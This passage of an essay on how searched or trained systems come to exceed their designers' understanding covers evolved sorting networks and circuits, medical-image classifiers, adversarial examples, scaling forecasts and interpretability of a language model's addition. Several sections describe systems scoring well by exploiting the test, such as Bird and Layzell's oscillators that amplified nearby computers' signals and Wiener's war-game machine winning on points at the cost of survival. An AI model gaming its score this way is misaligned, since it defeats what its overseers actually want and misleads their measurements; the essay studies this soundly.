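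Lovelace could have accepted all of this, since Turing fully understood his own program. His other reply challenges her more seriously. He estimated that sixty people would need about fifty years to write a program that imitated an adult mind, so he proposed writing a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. He wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but might still be able to predict some of the machine's behaviour.

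Turing expected readers to object that a machine's rules can't change, because those rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change during learning are more limited. In a neural network, for example, the training procedure stays fixed while the weights change. Engineers can make the machine learn a task without knowing how to program it to do that task.

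A trained network may follow rules that nobody has ever thought of. It therefore doesn't fit so well with the claim, from a modern defence of Lovelace in The American Scholar, that a computer "lets us think and preserves our thoughts in executable form". That claim does describe a payroll program well.

### Wiener, Samuel and the draughts program

Within ten years of Turing's paper, engineers had machines that learned. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), described how they played games. A simple program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the pieces it would win and how freely the remaining pieces could move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews its past games, finds weights that would have better separated the wins from the losses, and uses those in later games. Wiener reported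 that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a draughts (checkers) program could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener concluded that machines can go beyond the limitations of their designers, who lose an effective understanding of how the machines reach many of their decisions. He thought we might be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we build "sooner or later", but he worried that understanding could come too late to be useful. In his example, a machine runs a bottle factory for maximum output, and the owner might go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

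Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, disagreed in the same journal a few months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces his reply that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He said that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* includes newspaper coverage of the dispute. In later comments, Samuel praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed but still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

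Samuel was right that his program contained no magic. He had given it the rules of draughts, a list of considerations and a method for adjusting their weights, and its skill followed from these and the games it played. But he had not given it the ability to beat him, at least not in any form he could have used himself when playing. Similarly, someone can write down a set of axioms without knowing the theorems that follow from them.

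Samuel could also understand his program better than later engineers could understand theirs, because he had chosen the considerations himself. If the final weight for mobility was high, he could see that mobility was important. The weights in a neural network don't come with names. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished two fundamentally different approaches to the subject and said that only one aimed at a complete understanding of the intellectual processes involved.

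### Vary, score, keep, repeat

Turing compared the teaching of his child machine to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to an animal's genes, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. A search of this sort goes as follows:

1. Vary: make changed copies of the current candidates, often at random.
2. Score: test each copy.
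3. Keep: save the copies with the best scores and discard the rest.
4. Repeat: start again from the survivors.

None of these steps requires anybody to know why one candidate scores better than another. A person's judgment can replace a numerical score. The biologist Richard Dawkins bred line drawings on a computer by picking, in each generation, the one that looked most like an insect. In a passage quoted in *Without Miracles*, he recalls that he expected nothing more than a variety of tree-like shapes when he wrote the program.

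Sorting networks are a good example of the process because small ones are easy to follow. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each comparator looks at two positions and swaps the numbers there if the larger one comes first. For four positions, five comparators are enough:

(1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3)

If the numbers start as 4, 2, 3, 1, the first comparator changes them to 2, 4, 3, 1. The others then produce 2, 4, 1, 3, followed by 1, 4, 2, 3, then 1, 3, 2, 4 and finally 1, 2, 3, 4.

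This network has a short explanation. The first two comparators each put one pair in order. The third compares the smaller number from each pair, so the smallest of all ends up in position 1. The fourth compares the larger number from each pair, so the largest of all ends up in position 4. The fifth puts the middle two in order.

The network is also easy to test, because if it sorts every list of zeros and ones, it will sort any list of numbers. Suppose a network sorts some list wrongly, putting a 7 ahead of a 5. If we replace every number from 7 upwards with a 1 and every smaller number with a 0, the comparators will move these in the same way as before, apart from swaps between equal numbers, which make no difference. So a 1 will come out ahead of a 0. Any network that fails therefore fails on at least one list of zeros and ones, and with four positions there are only 2^4, or 16, of those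 to test.

Suppose a computer starts with the same network except that the last comparator is (1,2). This network sorts 12 of the 16 lists and fails on 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. The computer then tries replacing the last comparator with a randomly chosen pair. Of the six possible pairs, only (2,3) increases the number of lists sorted, to all 16. When the computer tries (2,3), it keeps the change and has found a perfect network without using the explanation above.

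A search isn't really necessary here, because a computer could try all 6^5, or 7,776, lists of five comparators. With sixteen positions there are 120 possible pairs, and so more than 10^124 lists of sixty comparators, which is far too many to try.

### Hillis's sorters

People had worked on the sixteen-position problem for years before anybody tried to evolve a solution. In 1962 two mathematicians published a method that needed 65 comparators and conjectured that this was the best possible. Others reduced the number to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and later that year Green designed a network with 60. According to Valsalam, who has also used evolution to design sorting networks, nobody knew whether Green's network was optimal.

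In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990), the computer scientist Danny Hillis worked on the problem with a parallel computer, breeding a population of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. The computer scored each network by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly, discarded the worse half, and made new networks by combining parts of the survivors and adding a few random changes. The best resulting network had 65 comparators.

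Hillis noticed that the population tended to settle on a fairly good network that no small change could improve, and that after a few generations most of the tests were too easy to separate one network from another. So he bred a second population of tests, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list that a network failed to sort. In an interview, Hillis compared a fairly good network to the top of a small hill. The tests evolve to exploit its faults, which shrinks the hill and forces the networks to move to another one. With parasites, the best network needed 61 comparators, one more than Green's.

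The result is impressive, but it relied partly on earlier human designs. Most of the best human designs began with the same 32 comparators, so Hillis started his population with those, and the search had to find only the rest.

Hillis talked about these experiments again in Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, recorded in 2016. He said the evolved programs sorted much more efficiently than any he could write. He could see every line of code but "couldn't explain how they worked". He suggested that some might not be understandable at all, if understanding means telling a story of causes and effects.

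Hillis could still establish that a network was correct without understanding it, as the chess spectator did with the queen sacrifice. A network with sixteen positions has 2^16, or 65,536, lists of zeros and ones to sort, and a computer can run through all of them. His remark is weaker evidence that *nobody* could understand the sorters, because he was recalling his own experience and didn't describe a long attempt by anybody to explain them. Some may have no explanation much shorter than a list of the cases, but that would be hard to prove.

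### A circuit with parts that connect to nothing

The list of comparators fully describes a sorting network. A circuit on a real chip also has physical properties that no diagram includes, and a search can use those too. Thompson (1997) let a search use them in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*.

Thompson used a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can set by sending it a string of bits. Configuring a 10 × 10 corner of the chip took 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. A clock would have made this easy, because the circuit could have counted ticks between one rise of the signal and the next, but Thompson didn't provide one. A signal passes through a cell in less than five nanoseconds, while the slower tone repeats once a millisecond,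 which is more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson began with 50 random strings. For each one, a desktop computer set up the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and measured the output voltage. The score was roughly the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. For each new generation, the computer kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen mostly for their high scores, flipping an average of about 2.7 bits in each. Testing 50 strings in each of 5,000 generations took about 250,000 tests, or roughly two weeks of continuous running at five seconds per test. Those tests covered only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^542 possible strings.

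The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800, the circuit worked except for rapid glitches on the higher tone, and by about generation 4,100, Thompson could find no fault in it.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He held cells' outputs constant, keeping each change that did no harm, until only 32 cells were left. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. One of them had an output that no other cell used, yet holding it constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields, but he couldn't say which.

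Thompson could explain some of the circuit's other behaviour. The circuit keeps time only through the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. It worked perfectly across the 10°C range it was exposed to during the search, but made mistakes when he warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. It also relied on its particular piece of silicon. When Thompson moved it to a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Later analysis explained more about the circuit, but not everything.

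Thompson explained why such circuits are hard to understand. Nobody could design one on paper, because that would mean solving equations for every interaction between the pieces of metal and silicon at once. Human designers therefore break a system into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and do the same again at the next level up. Their designs are understandable partly because the designers could not have produced them any other way. A search that only measures results doesn't need these restrictions, so it can use interactions that a designer would have had to forbid. The finished circuit may have no parts that can be explained separately.

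### Bird and Layzell's radio

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal, from transistors joined by programmable switches. Some of the circuits that scored well were amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory instead of generating their own. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, so the search had produced a crude radio.

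Bird and Layzell could explain these cheats fairly well once they knew where the signal came from. They had more trouble with the circuits that actually oscillated. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes their comment that it had "proved difficult to clarify" how those circuits worked. So an experimenter can understand why one design exploits the test without understanding another that does what she wanted.

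The radio also shows that a good score isn't enough to establish what someone has built. The circuits produced the right output in that laboratory, but they would have stopped producing it if someone had switched off the computers nearby.

### Gradient descent

Neural networks are usually trained by a method called gradient descent, which works much like these searches. Hillis listed it among the procedures that use results from one region of possible solutions to guide where to search next. The main difference is that in gradient descent the computer calculates which small changes to make instead of trying random ones.

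Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. The right output for an input of 3 is 6, and w starts at 1. The output is then 3, and the squared error, (3w − 6)², is 9. The slope of the squared error is 6(3w − 6), which is −18 here, so increasing w will reduce the error. If the computer increases w by 0.01 times the size of the slope, w becomes 1.18 and the squared error falls to about 6.05. After many repetitions, w gets very close to 2.

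In a large network, testing a change to each weight separately would take billions of runs for every step. A method called backpropagation works backwards from the error through the layers and finds the slopes for all the weights with only as much computation as a few runs. Random mutation provides no such information, so when one of Thompson's circuits scored badly, the computer had only the score and no indication of which of the 1,800 bits had caused the problem.

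Turing foresaw part of this advantage. He hoped that teaching a machine would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a mutation to fix it. Backpropagation does the tracing automatically, so nobody has to understand the weakness. The computer calculates that raising a certain weight would reduce the error, but nobody learns from this what the weight contributes to the network's ability.

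Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly as the weights change. A sorting network is a list of comparators, and each comparator is either in the list or not, so there is no slope to follow and random variation suits the problem better. The two methods differ only in how they search, and with either one, engineers can improve a system for weeks without being able to say how it works.

### What evolution rewarded and what engineers can reward

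Natural selection favored traits that helped creatures leave descendants, whereas engineers can reward any success they can measure, such as winning a game or producing a proof that passes a check. Wallace's puzzle about human mathematics therefore doesn't arise for a machine that engineers rewarded for doing mathematics. If our brains have gaps because our ancestors never needed certain ideas, a trained machine won't necessarily share those gaps, though its own objective may give it others.

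Evolution's test was better in one respect than the ones engineers use. It measured descendants directly, so an animal that left more of them in an odd way still passed. An engineer's score usually measures a stand-in for what she wants, so a design can score well without doing what she wants. Bird and Layzell's radio, for example, scored well in an odd way but was useless as an oscillator.

Evolution and engineers also have different resources. Evolution has had billions of years and an enormous number of creatures, far more than any training run. But a human generation takes 20 years or more, while Thompson could test a circuit in five seconds. A brain has to run on about 20 watts, fit through a birth canal and grow from a genome of less than a gigabyte. Engineers can give a machine a million times as much power and copy everything it has learned into another machine in minutes, whereas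 children do not inherit what their parents learned at school.

Evolution involved no understanding, because it had no designer. Engineers at least understand the training procedure, and they can save the network at any stage and run experiments on it. Interpretability researchers depend on these experiments, but the training would work just as well without them.

### Competence without comprehension

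Dennett described what evolution does as "competence without comprehension". He liked to quote a Victorian critic who thought it absurd that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought this summed up the theory exactly. He saw Turing's work as a second example, because Turing's imaginary machine can do perfect arithmetic by following rules, without understanding what arithmetic is.

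The human brain is the most important case. If natural selection produced it, then a process with no understanding has at least once produced beings that understand a great deal. This makes it hard to argue that a designer must understand an ability before building it. But we can't infer from this how much searching a particular ability will require, and evolution took a very long time to produce the brain.

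In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines above some threshold of complexity can build others as complicated as themselves or more so, while machines below it can build only simpler ones. A machine would seem to need a complete plan of its product as well as the tools for making it, which might suggest that it can only build things simpler than itself. Von Neumann pointed out that living things are an exception, because they reproduce and have become more complicated over the generations.

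Von Neumann's argument used a machine with three main parts: a builder that makes whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates the tape, and a controller that runs them in order. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine can reproduce itself. The builder makes a new builder, copier and controller, the copier duplicates the tape, and the controller puts the copy into the new machine. If a random change adds a working extra part to the description, the offspring will have a part that its parent lacked, and so will its own offspring. The builder does not have to understand what the tape describes to make the new part.

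This shows that a system can produce something more complex than itself. The extra part may not be useful, though. Most random additions would be harmful, so something still has to select the good ones.

The physicist Charles Bennett defined the *logical depth* of an object as, roughly, the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. A row of a billion zeros is shallow because it has a very short description and takes almost no time to print. A record of a billion coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest description is the list of results, which is quick to print. A deep object has a short description, but a computer needs a very long time to produce the object from it.

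AlphaZero's weights are probably deep in this sense, because the rules of chess and the learning procedure take up much less space than the weights, and producing the weights from them took an enormous amount of computing. Somebody might still find a shortcut, however. A network trained on a large part of the internet is a less clear case, because a full description of its training would have to include all that text, and a list of the weights could be shorter. Thompson's circuit might not be deep either, since its 1,800 bits take up less space than most programs that could search for them.

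Where logical depth applies, it helps explain how Lovelace and Turing could both be right. A person can write a short program and understand every line, as Lovelace required. She may still know very little about what it will have produced after running for a month because, as Turing said, knowing a fact doesn't mean seeing all its consequences.

### Can a mind design a greater one?

Some people accept all of this for circuits and draughts programs but deny that it could produce a mind greater than its designer's. The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar argument in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He pointed out that none of the billions of people who have lived has, working alone, designed an intelligence greater than their own, and inferred that a single human brain can't do it.

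The fact that none of the billions of people who have lived has built something smarter than themselves is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all of them never tried, and none had a computer until the middle of the twentieth century. The same reasoning in 1900 would have counted against aeroplanes, since billions of people had lived and none had flown one. Nor does anybody expect one person to build a superintelligence alone. Chollet agreed that civilization as a whole can achieve things that no individual brain could, and he thought that AI would continue to improve. He was arguing against the idea, which goes back to I. J. Good, that a machine would quickly improve itself far beyond us. Even if he was right to doubt this, thousands of engineers with a great many computers might still eventually produce something cleverer than any of them.

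Samuel's program played draughts better than Samuel could, which counts against a stronger version of the objection, that designers can't put in more intelligence than they have. A defender might reply that draughts is a narrow ability and shows nothing about intelligence in general. That is fair, but the defender must then explain why the principle should apply to general intelligence when it fails for every ability tested separately. Evolution is again difficult for the defender to explain, because it produced intelligence without using any.

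With search, a designer only has to set up a test that better designs pass more often than worse ones, rather than think of the better design herself. People can often set up a test they couldn't pass themselves. Someone who can't play chess, for example, can read the final score of a match. But the objection still has some force in subjects where people can't tell a better answer from a worse one, because a search there can't reliably select the better answers.

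### What the score leaves out

Choosing a score can be difficult. At first Thompson scored his circuits only on whether the output voltage was above or below a fixed level, and the search failed. It needed a score that rewarded very small improvements. With such a score, a quirk in the measurements gave a little credit to circuits that just connected the input to the output, and the population became stuck on them until he adjusted the formula. The search succeeded partly because Thompson understood how to score the circuits, though he didn't understand how the final circuit worked.

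Properties that the score doesn't measure are by-products of the search, and they may be good or bad. Thompson scored his circuit only on its response to two tones. When he tried other frequencies, it gave one steady output for everything above 4.5 kilohertz and the opposite output for everything below 1.6 kilohertz, as an engineer would have wanted. But the search had not rewarded reliability in the cold, and the circuit was unreliable at low temperatures.

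By-products can appear even without a search. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) studied well-known sorting algorithms, which people had written and understood completely. They changed the algorithms so that each number in a list followed the rules on its own, and they made some numbers unable to move. The lists could still largely sort themselves, sometimes by becoming less orderly for a while to get around a number that could not move. When the researchers mixed numbers that followed different algorithms, those with the same algorithm tended to gather together partway through the sorting, although no line of the code specifies this. Because the programs are short, people have a good chance of working out why it happens, which is much harder when the rules consist of billions of weights.

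Some of the most useful abilities of current AI systems seem to be by-products of a simple objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. So a system may develop an ability that nobody scored during training. But its designers can't count on getting such an ability, and they may not think to look for an unwelcome one.

Wiener warned of this danger in 1960. He expected countries to train learning machines for nuclear war on war games, since there would be no real wars to learn from. He wrote that if the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of "national survival".

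This method is hard to apply to superintelligence, which by definition covers nearly every domain, because many domains have no good score. Engineers can check millions of proofs or chess games in a day, but not millions of pieces of advice about how to run a country for the next fifty years. They could reward a machine for advice that experts find convincing, but that would train it to convince experts, and they would have no way to measure whether it had also become wise.

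## Which abilities of existing AI systems can their builders not explain?

Hillis's sorters and Thompson's circuit were small, yet researchers still couldn't explain parts of them. A modern neural network is far larger, and its builders can often measure an ability precisely but can't say how the network does it. Perhaps nobody has found the explanation yet, or perhaps no person could follow it. The published cases are good evidence that explanations are missing, but people often cite them for the much stronger claim that explanations can't exist.

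### Telling men from women by the backs of their eyes

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The photograph shows blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), and the fovea (a small pit that gives us our sharpest vision). Ophthalmologists have examined retinas since the mid-1800s, but they knew of no way to tell a man's retina from a woman's by looking.

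Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict age, sex, blood pressure, smoking and other facts related to heart disease. On new patients from two separate collections, the networks reached an AUC of 0.97 for sex. AUC is the chance that a network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's photograph than to a randomly chosen woman's, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. The networks could predict sex because they were trained to, but it was surprising that the photographs contained this information at all.

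Three years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) came close in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. They were clinicians who wrote no code and had an automated service design the network. With 173,819 photographs from 84,743 people, their network reached an AUC of 0.93 and was right 86.5% of the time. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, it was right 78.6% of the time.

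Results vary a good deal with the patients, and 0.97 is the top of the range. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of only 0.80 from the same kind of photograph in a mixed clinical population, though that is still well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Researchers first looked for an explanation in heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. Poplin's team asked ophthalmologists to describe 100 of them, and the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. But a heat map only shows where the useful information is. The maps also came from smaller, less powerful networks that the team had trained separately, so they may not show what the best network was using. Results from Korot's team suggested a different area, the fovea, because their network was right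 for 85.4% of the Moorfields eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of those with a diseased one.

In *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used such tools only to generate guesses. They trained their own network and had a computer alter retinal photographs until the network rated them as strongly male or strongly female. The "male" versions gained thick blood vessels and a dark ring around the optic disc. The team turned these observations into 14 measurements and compared men with women on 100 new photographs. Nine measurements differed. Because 14 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 0.7 false differences on average by chance alone, the team repeated the promising tests on another 400 photographs. Five differences appeared again. Men had a darker ring around the disc, more vessel branches, more junctions, a greater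 total vessel length, and more of one quarter of the retina covered by vessels.

People can learn to use these differences. *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), published by VCHRI, the Vancouver research institute behind the work, reports that 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts averaged 50% on the task before training, no better than guessing. Both groups did better after learning what to look for.

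The differences are small, though. The largest was in the number of junctions, where the average man was 0.3 standard deviations above the average woman. If the measurements follow bell curves, a randomly chosen man has more junctions than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time. If all five differences were independent, combining them would give an AUC of about 0.65. Three of them measure nearly the same thing, so the figure is probably lower. Delavari's own network scored between 0.68 and 0.79, and Poplin's scored 0.97, so most of the ability remains unexplained.

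Another group started from measurements that eye doctors already used, such as the angles of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a combination of these had reached an AUC of 0.78 for identifying sex in young adults. Delavari and colleagues object that the group tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for chance results. Even so, sex seems to show up in the retina as many slight differences that a network, unlike a person, adds up.

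Korot and colleagues thought the question of which features matter might go unanswered, because people can't match a network at combining billions of tiny variations between pixels. They may be right that people will never do the task as well by eye. But people can explain how a task is done without being able to do it themselves, as with a sum too hard to do in their heads, and within a couple of years researchers had identified five of the features.

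### Race from an X-ray

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believed they couldn't do themselves. The study treated race as a social category rather than a biological one. On about 680,000 chest X-rays from three collections, the networks reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99, and their performance fell only a little on a collection from a different hospital. Networks also did well on chest scans and on X-rays of hands and necks, and fairly well on mammograms, with an AUC of 0.81. A *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* says that radiologists do no better than chance on the task.

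Gichoya's team then tested several possible explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density gave 0.54 on the mammograms, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and build gave 0.65. When the team clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, the networks' AUC was still about 0.95.

When the team trained a network on images in which every racial group had the same mix of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75, which fits less well with the idea that disease hardly matters. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the smaller training set might explain some of the drop.

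They also damaged the images to find out where the information was. Networks still did well after a filter had removed all the coarse structure, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Networks did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, which leaves just 16 grey squares. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. The team could not isolate any feature that was responsible.

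This failure came after a serious search, so it is stronger evidence than Hillis's recollection that he couldn't explain his sorters. But later researchers have made progress. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes two of their findings. One group identified race using only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which discards all the anatomy. Another found that technical settings, including the direction from which the technician took the X-ray, contribute a lot. So the networks may partly be detecting how hospitals X-ray people rather than anything in their bodies. A radiologist has no reason to attend to this, and it would explain why the information seemed to be everywhere in the image.

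Gichoya and colleagues worried that a network trained to diagnose disease might use race as a shortcut, and that engineers couldn't remove information they couldn't locate. Sutariya and Petersen tested some simple remedies on diagnostic networks. To measure how much information about race a network contained, they froze its weights and trained one extra layer to predict race from its internal numbers. Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs reduced the AUC of these predictions from 0.62 to 0.59 on X-rays from a second hospital system and barely affected diagnosis, but it made no difference on X-rays from the first system. The improvement was small, but engineers achieved it without fully explaining how the network detects race. Sutariya and Petersen also note that a network's ability to detect race doesn't show that it uses race in diagnosis.

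### Radio circuits that look random

On chips for very high radio frequencies, the shape of the metal determines how signals pass through. Engineers normally pick a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions. Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits*, let a computer use almost any shape.

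Their method treats the metal layer as a grid of small squares, each either filled or empty. A neural network learns to estimate how a given pattern will carry and scatter signals, which is much faster than a full physics simulation. A search then tries patterns until it finds one that meets the specification according to the network's estimates. This takes minutes. A grid of 20 × 20 squares would allow 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120, patterns, and hardly any of them look like anything an engineer would draw.

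Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, said in the university's announcement that the structures look randomly shaped and that humans "cannot really understand them, but they can work better". He also said human designers still have to correct some of the method's mistakes.

The remark is true of how the patterns look to an engineer, but it was a comment to a press office, not the result of a long attempt to explain a pattern. The physics has been known since the nineteenth century, whereas with Thompson's unconnected cells it was in doubt. A computer can calculate the current in every square, and an engineer can empty one square and rerun the simulation to see what changes. She can answer any question about the circuit this way, one at a time, but she lacks a short account that would answer many at once. Such an account may not exist if hundreds of squares each contribute a little,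 but nobody has shown that it doesn't.

### Patterns that predict well and look like noise

Someone can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network will label it a cat. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and for years many regarded these errors as malfunctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks were responding to real patterns in the pictures. They said that ordinary collections of pictures are full of these "non-robust features", which are highly predictive but brittle, and therefore incomprehensible to humans.

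Suppose the right label for a picture is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and a feature is any number calculated from the picture. A feature is useful if the label multiplied by the feature is above zero on average. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero after an opponent has made the most damaging change to each picture that the rules allow, such as altering every pixel by a tiny amount. A useful non-robust feature has an average above zero on ordinary pictures but not on the altered ones.

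A made-up example shows how a pattern can be reliable but invisible to people. In this example, each picture has 10,000 pixels whose brightness varies randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Cat pictures are brighter by 0.02 per pixel, and dog pictures are darker by 0.02. Nobody could see such a small shift among variations fifty times as large. But adding up all the pixels gives about +200 for a cat and −200 for a dog, with a standard deviation of only 100, so the sign of the total identifies the animal 97.7% of the time. If an opponent darkens every pixel of a cat picture by 0.04, the expected total falls from +200 to −200, and a network that relies on the total will usually answer "dog", even though the picture looks the same to people.

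Ilyas and colleagues tested their claim by training a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people, such as dogs labelled as cats. They had altered each picture slightly until another network gave it a different label, chosen at random, and then recorded that label as the correct one. The network trained only on these pictures labelled about 63% of ordinary pictures correctly, where guessing among the ten categories would get 10%. The visible animals in the training pictures could not have taught it to do this, so the invisible alterations must have contained information about real cats and dogs.

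Since then, researchers have questioned how strange and how useful these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that they help much less when a network learns by some method other than matching pictures to labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use such features, and instead exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights. So the theory seems to explain many of these errors, but not all.

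The word "incomprehensible" is also too strong. People can't see the pattern in my example of a non-robust feature, but they can understand it completely after one paragraph: add up the pixels and look at the sign. Real non-robust features are messier, and nobody has catalogued them. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can depend on patterns our eyes will never pick out, so we can't find out what a network is using just by looking at its images.

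### Forecasting a language model

A language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. Engineers call its average error the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the piece that actually comes next. They can forecast this number surprisingly well. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

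loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text used in training. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion pieces, the formula gives about 1.94. Making both ten times larger gives about 1.81. Other researchers have since revised the constants, but the general shape has held up.

The same formula is almost no help in predicting whether the larger model will be able to add five-digit numbers. The loss is an average over many kinds of text, and sums make up very little of it. If one piece of text in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning to add lowers the loss on each of those answers by 5, the average falls by 0.00005, which is far too little to notice. If a model acquires thousands of skills at different times, the average can fall smoothly even though each skill arrives quite suddenly. Similarly, an insurer can forecast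 the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both predictable and unpredictable results of training. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But in one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds, when the result might suggest otherwise. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew larger, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

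In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They listed dozens, including arithmetic. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the sudden jumps in performance mostly came from how researchers scored the tests.

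A sum with a five-digit answer illustrates their point. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model therefore seems to learn to add rather suddenly if only fully correct answers are counted, even though its accuracy on each digit improves gradually.

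I think both sides were partly right. The underlying improvement is often gradual, but someone who needs the right total can't use an answer with only four of its five digits correct, so for her the jump is real. And a gradual measure helps forecasters only if they think of it in advance. Abilities remained hard to predict after the dispute died down. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined earlier studies and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple predictable trend in only 39% of cases. By 2026, leading models could easily solve the sums and word puzzles from the original dispute, but developers still had no general method for listing a model's abilities before training it.

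This failure to predict an ability doesn't show whether people can understand it once it has appeared. Addition is a good test because researchers have since looked inside a model to find out how it adds.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

A network's individual units are hard to interpret because one unit may respond to many unrelated things. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic therefore trained a substitute for part of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It imitates the original but is built from "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A person can often tell what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, the researchers can then diagram which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report the results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

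When the model received the sum 36 + 59, the diagram showed roughly the following:

1. Some features responded to the approximate size of each number, and others to its last digit.
2. On one path, the features for approximate size combined to give a rough total of about 92.
3. On another path, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activated a feature for totals ending in 5.
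4. The two paths met, and the model's output was 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

This works whenever the rough total is less than 5 away from the true one, because only one number in that range has the right last digit. Nobody designed the method, and schools don't teach it, but a child could follow it. The method also helps to explain other behaviour. The same "6 plus 9" feature became active when the model was completing a journal reference and had to work out the year from the volume number and the year the journal began.

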